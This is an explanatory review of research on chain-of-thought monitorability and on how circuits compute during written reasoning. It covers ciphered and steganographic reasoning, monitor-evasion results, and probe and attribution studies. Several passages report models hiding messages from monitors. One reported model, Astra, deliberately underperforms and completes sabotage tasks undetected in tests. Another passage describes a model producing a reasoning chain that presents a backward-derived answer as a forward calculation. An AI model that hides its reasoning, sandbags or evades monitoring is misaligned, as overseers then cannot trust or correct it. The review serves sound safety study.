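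They switched off the chain of thought and had the models hide the work in their visible answers, so they could measure this ability separately from how well a model controls its chain of thought.

Several leading models could hide a message accurately without attracting a monitor's attention. But when they used methods that work in any kind of text, none of them did better at the shell game by hiding their calculations than by answering immediately. The first few hidden results were usually right, but the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models calculated those first steps silently and then only recorded them, which amounts to hiding a message.

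Training narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't close it. Models learned to hide messages and to reason in openly unreadable text much faster than they learned to calculate in secret, which some never learned to do.

The exception was a visible task that left unusually many arbitrary choices to the model. On that task, GPT-5.5 doubled its no-CoT accuracy, which had been close to guessing, so the hidden text must have helped with the calculation, a simple one with two possible states. Steganographic reasoning is therefore difficult but possible for current models, and nobody has yet observed it in a production model.

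### Reasoning in a cipher compared with plain text

Openly unreadable reasoning is easier, but it still greatly hurts most models' performance. When Schulz and colleagues gave models instructions and a few examples, only GPT-5.5 did measurably better at the shell game with unreadable written steps than with none.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, had the same difficulty with ROT-13, a well-known cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. They asked four open models, including DeepSeek-R1, to reason in it. None could do so coherently, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but its weights aren't public, so Fang and Marks couldn't have studied its activations.

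A model that can read and write a cipher may still be unable to reason in it. One likely reason is that ordinary training text contains very little reasoning in ciphers. Ciphered words also split into more tokens than English words, so recording the same step takes more tokens.

Fang and Marks therefore fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to write its reasoning in the cipher and its answers in English. They tested it on 50 multi-step questions. In one, the model had to name the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born, which requires identifying Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento.

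In its ciphered reasoning, the model correctly identified the person in 73.5% of cases and the state in 83.7%. So in at least a tenth of cases, it wrote the right state without correctly writing the person. It may have guessed the state, or it may have recalled the person silently, so even here some of the reasoning may have happened outside the text.

### Recovering the text from the activations

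Fang and Marks used ROT-13, which anyone can decode by hand, so they could check their results. They asked whether someone who didn't know the cipher could recover the reasoning from the activations alone.

Fang and Marks applied the logit lens while the model was writing. In the middle and later layers, the top token was often the English word that the model was about to write in cipher, most often around layer 58 of 80. The model seems to have computed each word in English and converted it to cipher near the end of the forward pass. They compare this to earlier findings that the middle layers of multilingual models tend to represent text in the language that dominated training.

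To turn these readings into a transcript, they went through four steps:

1. They took the logit lens's top word at every token of the ciphered reasoning.
2. They removed repetitions.
3. A model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the remaining words as a readable English paragraph.
4. A larger model compared the paragraph with the true reasoning and graded how close it was.

Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 hardly improved the transcripts, but keeping only the lens's high-confidence words helped considerably. Fang and Marks call the complete method's accuracy substantial.

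The grade needs a baseline because all 50 questions ask for a state capital and the small model could write a plausible paragraph from very few words. Fang and Marks provided one by grading pairs of transcripts from unrelated questions. The procedure still wasn't fully blind, because they identified layer 58 as the best layer by comparing its words with the correct translation, which a real auditor wouldn't have. An auditor could instead try every layer and see which one produced coherent English, but that would add a step.

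The experiment shows that activations can be readable even when the text isn't, but the cipher was also an easy case. The model had learned it from translations of its own English reasoning, through a light form of fine-tuning that may have left most of its internal representations unchanged. A code that developed on its own during reinforcement learning might have no word-for-word equivalent in English, and the logit lens could then fail.

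### How readable are current models' chains of thought?

In late 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind found very little unreadable reasoning in five models. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. The table gives the averages as percentages of the top score.

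| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain scored below 2 for legibility. The lower ratings were mostly for repetitive or convoluted text and for DeepSeek-R1's occasional switches to Chinese. The final solution never appeared in some of GPT-OSS's chains.

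Emmons and colleagues tested the rater by deliberately damaging chains of thought. When they translated the text into a cipher or an invented language, the legibility score dropped to half or less, so the rater would probably notice openly encoded reasoning. Text that hid a calculation while appearing to discuss another subject could still look fully legible, though it might lose points for coverage because the steps towards the answer would be missing.

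The scores were computed only for correct answers to problems from difficult benchmarks, chosen because a model is more likely to need its chain on them. Even a hard benchmark can include questions that a model could answer immediately. Full coverage also doesn't make a chain faithful, since a complete proof would get the top score even if the model had found the answer in another way.

Other studies define legibility differently, so their scores aren't comparable with these. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions one study that measures how well a weaker model can use the text to reject bad answers, and another that asks people to judge the text. It also warns that each sentence of a chain can make sense even when the text skips a step that only a strong model could fill in.

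Deployed models have shown isolated oddities in their wording. Fang and Marks cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that GPT-5 used ordinary words such as "marinade" in its reasoning for no apparent reason. These words may or may not carry meaning for the model. A paraphrase test could help to find out, but it would require access to the chains of thought.

### From poor control to Astra

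A model that can encode its reasoning can't use this to avoid a monitor unless it can also control its chain of thought. In March 2026, most models could barely do so, a result that OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented as reassuring. The researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had used a forbidden word, then used it four more times.

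Six months later, models' control over the wording of their reasoning had improved sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from OpenAI's documentation for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. A model that can avoid a word is still far from being able to reason in code, and the text usually remains readable. But because newer models follow simple instructions more often, their failures to do so no longer offer much protection.

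OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, adds that monitorability fell at most output lengths. The trend seems to have continued in the next version, which OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

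OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary or seemingly unrelated text. This agrees with the difficulty that Schulz and colleagues found, but successful concealment would leave readers little evidence. OpenAI mostly saw Astra omit reasoning instead. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, at the highest reasoning settings, contained only tool calls and no chain of thought.

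### Unreadable steps are still written steps

A monitor that reads the chain of thought fails whether the model omits its reasoning or encodes it, but the computation happens in different places in the two cases. A model that reasons in a cipher still writes down its results and builds on them in later passes, so it does no more within a single pass than it would when reasoning in English. Deleting the ciphered text would hurt the performance of a model that needed it, just as deleting English text would.

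Liu and colleagues used this difference to tell the cases apart. Besides rewording the chain, they replaced it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem. This should hurt a model that encodes its reasoning, because the content is gone. They also trained a version of their model to write irrelevant reasoning before a correct answer, making its text effectively filler. As expected, replacing that text had much less effect than it did on the ordinary model. In the version with substitute words, the effect of replacement varied between puzzles, so the two tests don't yet separate the cases cleanly.

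The difference also affects what a monitor could do. If the steps are in the text, a monitor may be able to decode them, disrupt them by rewording the text, or read the corresponding words in the activations, as Fang and Marks did. These methods don't work on a step the model never wrote, which leaves only the model's activations and actions to examine.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, separately measures how well a model does without a chain of thought and how well it controls the chain it writes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. The March study found that one kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced it, so its effect probably depends on the details of training.

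No-CoT ability improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction before fine-tuning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues from further evidence that the link between perplexity and no-CoT ability is consistent. Developers can hardly avoid lowering perplexity, because better prediction is the basic aim of pre-training. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

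In September, OpenAI suggested that Astra's ability to evade monitors might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because OpenAI had seen no hidden reasoning in the text. If models keep getting better at solving tasks without a chain of thought, more tasks will fall within that limit, even if no model ever learns to hide reasoning in its text.

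## What do the circuits compute while a model writes out its reasoning?

Suppose a model is multiplying 8493 by 7, one digit at a time from the right. It has written "3*7=21, digit 1, carry 2", and the next line should be "9*7=63, digit 5, carry 6". Each token in that line comes from its own forward pass, and some passes require more computation than others. To write "9*7", the network has to pick 9 as the next digit to multiply, which takes a little planning, and then copy the digits from the problem. It can recall 63 from memory. To write the digit 5, it has to do a new calculation, adding the carry from the line above (63 + 2 = 65).

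The text doesn't show whether the network works this way. For example, the network might compute the digit from the original numbers without using the written carry.

### Changing a carry

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained the open model Qwen-2.5-1.5B to write multiplications in this format. When it had to answer immediately, the model had trouble with products of two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. It was almost always right when it wrote out the steps. It did about as well when the researchers removed words such as "digit" and "carry" from the steps and kept only numbers and symbols.

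They then took about 10,000 chains for multiplying four-digit numbers, changed one number in each, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one chain, they changed the first carry from 2 to 4. The table shows what should happen if the model uses the written carry.

| Step | Original | With the altered carry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 = 21 | digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 |
| 9 × 7 = 63, plus carry | digit 5, carry 6 | digit 7, carry 6 |
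| 4 × 7 = 28, plus carry | digit 4, carry 3 | digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 = 56, plus carry | digit 9, carry 5 | digit 9, carry 5 |
| 8493 × 7 | 59451 | 59471 |

The model did write 59471. Across all the chains, its final answer exactly matched the one that followed from the altered number in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. Some of these cases were easy because the altered number was the final product itself, so the model only had to copy it.

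About half of the failures, 1,291, came from shortcuts. In one chain, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model then gave the same product as it would have without the change, apparently by copying 7967. In 767 other cases, the model made a mistake when adding up the partial products, which doesn't show that it ignored the altered number.

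Zhu and colleagues conclude that written numbers work like variables in a computer program, which later steps read and use. The reasoning model that Kang and colleagues studied also used the written numbers, but it had learned to check them and usually corrected an altered digit. However, that model could probably do its three-digit additions without the text, whereas Zhu's model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, couldn't multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Qwen-2.5-1.5B also hadn't learned to check the numbers, because it had trained on chains that followed one fixed procedure, with no examples of finding and correcting a mistake.

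### How much work fits between two written numbers

The model's second task was to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. It solved this by filling in a second grid. Each entry is the larger of the entries above and to the left, plus the number in that cell of the original grid. If the entries above and to the left are 20 and 56 and the cell contains 61, the new entry is 56 + 61 = 117. Altering these entries changed the final answer as predicted more often than altering the multiplications did.

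Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written numbers with special vectors, each encoding a whole number with ten slots per digit. This barely affected multiplication but lowered accuracy by 9% on grids of four by five numbers. Storing the value therefore matters more than the form it is stored in, although the model needed extra training and components to use the vectors.

For five-by-five grids, the researchers then merged neighbouring entries so that the model wrote nine vectors instead of 25 and had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding between one vector and the next. Probes could still predict values of one or two digits from the model's activations, but their accuracy on larger values dropped to almost zero. The researchers infer that the network can do only a limited amount of computation between two written values.

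Three rounds seem few for a network with dozens of layers, so the limit probably reflects what this model had learned rather than what a forward pass can hold. The size of a value is also correlated with its place in the grid. All the numbers are positive, so the sums grow towards the bottom right, where the model has more earlier results to rely on and has had more chances to make a mistake.

### Do the results exist before the model writes them?

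An altered number can change what follows even if the model had an answer of its own before it started writing. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for such early answers in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Their problems were short sets of equations with single-digit values. Given "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", a model would write:

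A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The researchers trained a separate probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000, with no sums shared between the two sets. The table shows the best accuracy that any probe reached on Qwen2.5-7B before the chain of thought started and during it. The first three rows come from problems of the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2". In the last row, the model didn't need the variable to find the answer.

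| Variable | Operations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 23% | 100% |
| A, the answer | 3 | 18% | 100% |
| C, when irrelevant | 1 | 44% | 24% |

The model seems to have started on the simplest sums while it read the problem, including one it would never need, but at that point it had hardly any of the later results. The probe accuracies for the chain itself are less informative than they look, because a probe can easily read a number already in the text. The timing is better evidence. On the two-step problems, the probes in all nine models first passed 90% accuracy in the equation where the model stated the value.

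Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching on two-step problems, replacing activations at one equation and four layers at a time with those from another problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the chain of thought often made the model give the other problem's answer, but patching the problem statement rarely did, even at "B = 2 + 3", where the probes had found traces of the result. In some other model families, those activations had a weak influence.

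The patches also showed where each step gets its input. Patching worked at the equation the model was writing and at the most recent one containing the information it needed. To write "A = 1 + 5", for example, the model relied on "B = 5" in the chain rather than the original sum. Kudo and colleagues call this a recency bias. It explains how a chain can save computation, since the network can look up a finished result instead of deriving it again.

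When Llama 3.2 3B made mistakes, a probe often found the right value of B a few tokens before the model wrote a wrong one. The researchers don't know what went wrong in between. In these cases the network failed after it had already computed the result, but someone reading the text would have concluded that it had added incorrectly.

The paper calls the chains faithful, and for these problems the network does compute the values in the order they are written. But the conditions favoured that result, since every prompt contained three solved examples that spelled out each step, and the models got nearly all the problems right. The experiment also couldn't test whether a model uses its chain this way when it can recall an answer directly, as R1 seems to have done on many exam questions.

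### Fetch first, then compute

Attribution graphs suggest a similar division of labour within a single pass. Lindsey and colleagues found that in their graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, often only features in the lower layers mattered for the prediction at earlier token positions, while features in every layer mattered at the last position. The network seems to retrieve what it needs from earlier tokens at an early stage and do much of the remaining work at the current position. That fits the step from "B = 5" to "A = 1 + 5" quite well, though the graphs covered all kinds of prompts, not just written reasoning.

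The graphs can also show when the model wrote a step without doing the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases where Haiku had to work out an intermediate value in a chain of thought.

In the first case, the model needed the square root of 64. The graph indicated that the model actually computed the 8, and that the user's suggested answer didn't contribute to the result.

In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate internally, but it wrote down a number anyway. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph, though they couldn't rule out that their method had missed one. For instance, the model might have favoured certain digits because they are common in cosines.

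The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. The next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication led to features for 4 / 5 = 0.8, and the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.76, so 0.8 looks like a slightly inaccurate calculation.

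Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested in the cosine problem, the model's chain of thought always ended at the suggested answer. When they did the same in the square-root problem, the model always got 8 and the correct final answer, after some second-guessing.

In the third case, the model does use the written cosine, which it then multiplies by 5. But it got that cosine by working backward from the expected answer, while the text presents the calculation as running forward. An experimenter who only altered the 0.8 might see the final answer change and conclude that the model had derived the answer from the cosine.

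Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to these examples. They constructed the prompts and had a clear idea of what they would find, so they didn't test whether an auditor without that expectation could detect the same thing. The graphs also take attention as given, so the researchers couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all.

### Plans for later words

A forward pass can also prepare words that the model will write several words later. Lindsey and colleagues found this when Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme at the end of that line.

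To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those two words and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or their tools may have missed the plan.

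Solving a problem takes reasoning, unlike writing a couplet, but the model still has to plan which steps to take. Kudo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ye et al. (a different team from the one that measured logit margins after corruption) in which a model represented in advance which variables it would need. Training or solved examples had largely fixed the order of the steps in the arithmetic chains above, so we can learn little from those experiments about how a model makes such plans.

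### One graph for every step

Lindsey and colleagues studied their graphs by hand. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) automated the analysis in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* to find out whether the graphs for wrong steps differ from those for right ones.

They replaced the MLP in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder. They then did the following for every step in a chain of thought:

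1. They built an attribution graph for the step.
2. They kept the parts that accounted for most of the influence on the output, typically 80%.
3. They summarised the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected.
4. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A program checked the Boolean and arithmetic steps. A larger Llama model judged the steps from the word problems, and people reviewed a substantial share of them.

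The table gives each classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The last row shows the best of ten other methods, which used the model's output probabilities or its ordinary activations.

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
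| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best other method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain information about errors, especially in arithmetic, but the classifiers transferred poorly to other tasks. One trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than a simple measure based on output probabilities, even though the word problems are full of arithmetic. Two did worse than guessing on a new task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns, so a developer would need labelled examples of each kind.

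Even on familiar tasks, the classifier would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so that task would produce more than 400 false alarms for every real error. The researchers present the method as a scientific tool and say it requires too much computation for routine checking.

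The shape of the graph was the least important part, although they describe the patterns as structural fingerprints. The arithmetic score dropped from 92.5% to 90.9% without the measures of connectivity, and to 88.3% without the measures of how active and influential individual features were.

### Correcting a step by switching off a feature

In one case, the classifier led the researchers to the specific cause of an error. While evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7 and ended up with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, based most strongly on an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplying.

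Zhao and colleagues reran the model up to that point and set this feature to zero. The model now wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

This shows that the feature drove the wrong step. It is less clear why the feature was so active, since it sits in the last layer and may only pass on the result of computation in earlier layers. Suppressing a feature that promotes multiplication could also cause errors in steps where multiplication is correct. Two corrected examples are too few to show how often such a repair would work, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

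### Comparing the circuit with the text

A written step can be correct without accurately describing how the model got there, as with Haiku's explanation of its addition. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such mismatches by comparing circuits with the written steps. Their system, CIE-Scorer, also works on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

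Tracing every token would take too much memory, so the system picks a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came next. It builds a small attribution graph around these tokens and compresses the graph into a vector. It makes a second vector by averaging the model's activations over all the tokens in the sentence. It then links the vectors of each kind into a graph of the whole chain of thought and measures the distance between the two graphs. It treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

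The chains covered logic puzzles, common misconceptions, algebra and biology, and people had labelled them as faithful or unfaithful. CIE-Scorer matched the labels for 69% of the logic chains and 78% of the chains about misconceptions, while the best other methods reached 57.5% and 68%. Its scores for algebra and biology were 77% and 78%, but two of the paper's tables disagree about which score belongs to which subject. A language model that read only the text scored 74% on algebra, a few points below CIE-Scorer.

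Zhao and colleagues' method, adapted for the same purpose, scored 68% on misconceptions and 63% on algebra, but ran out of memory on the other two datasets. Selecting tokens reduced peak memory by about half.

The distance does not directly measure how far the text departs from the computation, for two reasons. First, the system represents the text by activations from layer 15 of the same model, so it compares two descriptions of the network's internal state. Second, Shen and colleagues trained the system to give a small distance to chains labelled faithful and a large one to the rest. Those labels were based on what people could observe, such as a chain that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, without knowledge of what the network had computed. A high score therefore shows that circuits help predict human judgements of faithfulness, which is useful but not the same as checking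 those judgements against the circuit.

The system transferred well between some subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained it on biology and tested it on logic, it did as well on one measure as when they trained it on logic. Transfer to or from algebra was mostly poor.

### What reasoning training changes

All these models either were ordinary chat models or had learned a fixed procedure from examples. Training a model to write long chains of thought could change its circuits. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied this in *Thinking Sparks!* by comparing Qwen models before and after such training.

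The researchers built their circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, so these circuits are coarser than ones built from features. To find them, they ran a model on a normal and an altered prompt, estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in output, and kept the strongest connections. They called a head emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

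The circuit of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model contained 56 attention heads. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger reasoning model's outputs, added 32. When Park and colleagues themselves trained the model on worked solutions, 34 new heads appeared, and nearly all lasted until the end of training. Reinforcement learning added only 19 or 20, depending on the problems used. During that training, heads joined and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search for useful heads that mostly improves circuits the model already has.

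They then switched off five to ten heads at a time in two distilled models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Model and heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, heads only in the original circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
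| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, heads only in the original circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

The smaller model got worse without the emergent heads, but on two of the four tests its score fell further when the researchers switched off heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit. The larger model improved on three tests without its emergent heads. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem and the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 to four. These results don't establish that the emergent heads carry out the reasoning.

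The choice of text may also have shaped the circuits. The researchers represented reasoning with openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem", while typical openings for the original model included "To determine the molecular". Some of the emergent heads could therefore help produce the new style of writing rather than the reasoning.

They examined Qwen3-8B, which users can run with thinking on or off, and found no heads that were active only with thinking on. With thinking off, a much larger set of heads became active, which they interpret as compensation for the missing text. Disabling some of these heads improved the model's score on single attempts but reduced the range of problems it could solve over many attempts. If this interpretation is right, a model that can't write its steps uses more of its network at once, as expected if it has to do several steps in the same pass.

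Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features, then inserted features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. In the open model Pythia-2.8B, inserting a small set of these features made the right answers to GSM8K problems more probable. In the 70-million-parameter version, it had no reliable effect. The useful information was spread over many features, not only the highest-ranked ones.

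This is consistent with written steps leaving results in the activations that the model can use when it answers. But an answer can become more probable and still rank far below the model's top prediction. Both models are also tiny compared with current reasoning models, and the contrast between them is based on only two sizes.

### Short problems, one step at a time

The experiments with altered carries and patched equations show most clearly what a forward pass adds to a written chain. In those tasks, the network mostly looks up a recent result and does one small operation with it. The researchers could be this precise because they knew every intermediate value in advance and the chains followed a fixed pattern.

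Circuit methods are similarly narrow. An attribution graph explains one predicted token, and even the automated versions treat a chain as a series of separate steps or sentences. A graph for the step 7 × 14 = 98 can show which feature triggered the multiplication, but not whether the model would have noticed an error in that step three lines later.

Most of this work also used models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and often far fewer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the main exception, but it doesn't write the long chains typical of reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking could obscure the computation behind a single step.

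## Is the single forward pass the right unit for studying reasoning models?

Circuit methods explain one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands. Some researchers therefore use sentences as their basic unit, or study the range of chains a model could write for the same prompt. Others are trying to extend circuit methods to a whole chain.

### The case against

One difficulty with studying single forward passes is that a chain of thought can take thousands of them. Bogdan and colleagues had the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solve ten hard mathematics problems, and its chains averaged 4,208 tokens. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits its method finds, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. At two hours per token, analyzing a chain of average length would take about 8,400 hours, or four years of full-time work.

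Researchers don't need to trace every token, but they do have to choose which ones to trace, and the choice affects the results. Zhao and colleagues normally built their error-detecting graphs at the last token of a reasoning step. When they used the last token of the previous step instead, the arithmetic score fell from 92.5% to 86.0%.

Sampling is another difficulty. A single forward pass gives the same probabilities for the same input, but the sampler can pick a different token, which may change the rest of the chain. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is inadequate for studying what caused an answer, because it is one sample from a distribution of possible chains and another sample may reach a different answer.

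Sampling also interferes with the many circuit methods that rely on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a component's activity changes slightly. A slight change in activity shifts the probability of a token, but the sampled token usually stays the same, so ordinary gradients can't be computed from the final answer back through the written text.

Finally, a graph for one token explains little about why a model changed its approach. If a model writes "Alternatively" and switches to a new method, a graph can show which features promoted that word, but not that the new method will produce the right answer 28 sentences later or that the old one would have failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise reports that most current methods for finding circuits explain a specific token, and that summarising the computation behind longer behaviour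 remains difficult.

In slides for a 2026 talk on their paper, Macar and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought is to a reasoning model what activations are to a forward pass. On this view, researchers should study sentences as the model's intermediate states.

### The case for

Every token in a chain still comes from a forward pass, and only sampling happens between passes. Suppose the model sampled "Alternatively", which had a probability of 40%. The draw was random, but the network computed the probability, and a graph can help explain it. The objection about sampling therefore applies more to conclusions about a whole chain than to the study of a single pass.

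Some computation also never reaches the text. DeepSeek V3 worked out numbers internally at token positions that held only dots, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got its value for a cosine by dividing the user's suggested answer by 5. Resampling Haiku's chain of thought could have shown that its answer depended on the user's suggestion, but not that the network had divided the suggestion by 5.

### Sentences as the unit

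Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences as a compromise between tokens and paragraphs. In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar note that a chain usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and that a sentence often makes a single claim. A paragraph is more likely to mix several steps. They call a sentence a thought anchor if it has an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning.

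The model solved each of the ten problems 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers took one chain that reached the right answer and one that didn't. These 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, where the model could write something else.

If the model writes nearly the same sentence again, the comparison reveals little. They therefore counted only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a small language model that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of a sentence is the difference between the two distributions of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

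importance = Σ p′(a) × ln[p′(a) / p(a)]

The sum is over all answers a, where p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a when the sentence is kept, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. Suppose 80% of continuations reach 19 and 20% reach 20 with the original sentence, while 30% reach 19 and 70% reach 20 with a different one. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. If the two distributions are the same, the importance is zero.

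Sentences that make a plan or express doubt had the most influence by this measure. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but scored lower. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations scored highest, probably because that test understates the influence of plans that lead to a decisive calculation later. The pattern also appeared in a second model, with 8 billion parameters.

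The choice of problems makes high scores more likely, because a sentence can only change the outcome if the outcome isn't already settled. On exam questions where R1's answer is readable before it writes anything, most sentences would probably score close to zero. The estimates are also noisy where the model nearly always writes the same thing, since fewer than ten of the 100 replacements may differ in meaning.

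### Attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention patterns to look for important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from all sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some concentrated it on a few sentences. The researchers called these receiver heads and identified them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest.

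The same heads tended to stand out across problems (a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data). They attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and checks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 and likewise reports that many of the influential sentences were about planning or reflecting on the work.

To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. When they switched off 256 heads, the gap was only four points, well within the margin of error. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the difference was clear only when over a quarter of the model's heads were switched off.

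Attention weights don't establish causation, so the third method blocks attention. The researchers prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. This maps which sentences directly affect which others. The drawback is that the model was never trained on text with a sentence hidden in this way.

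The resampling and attention methods agree consistently but weakly, although the slides describe them as converging on the same sentences. Attention from receiver heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's influence on later sentences under resampling. For blocked attention, the correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling measures a sentence's total effect, while blocking is meant to isolate its direct effect. Position also complicates the receiver-head results, because later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention.

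### Twenty bits or nineteen

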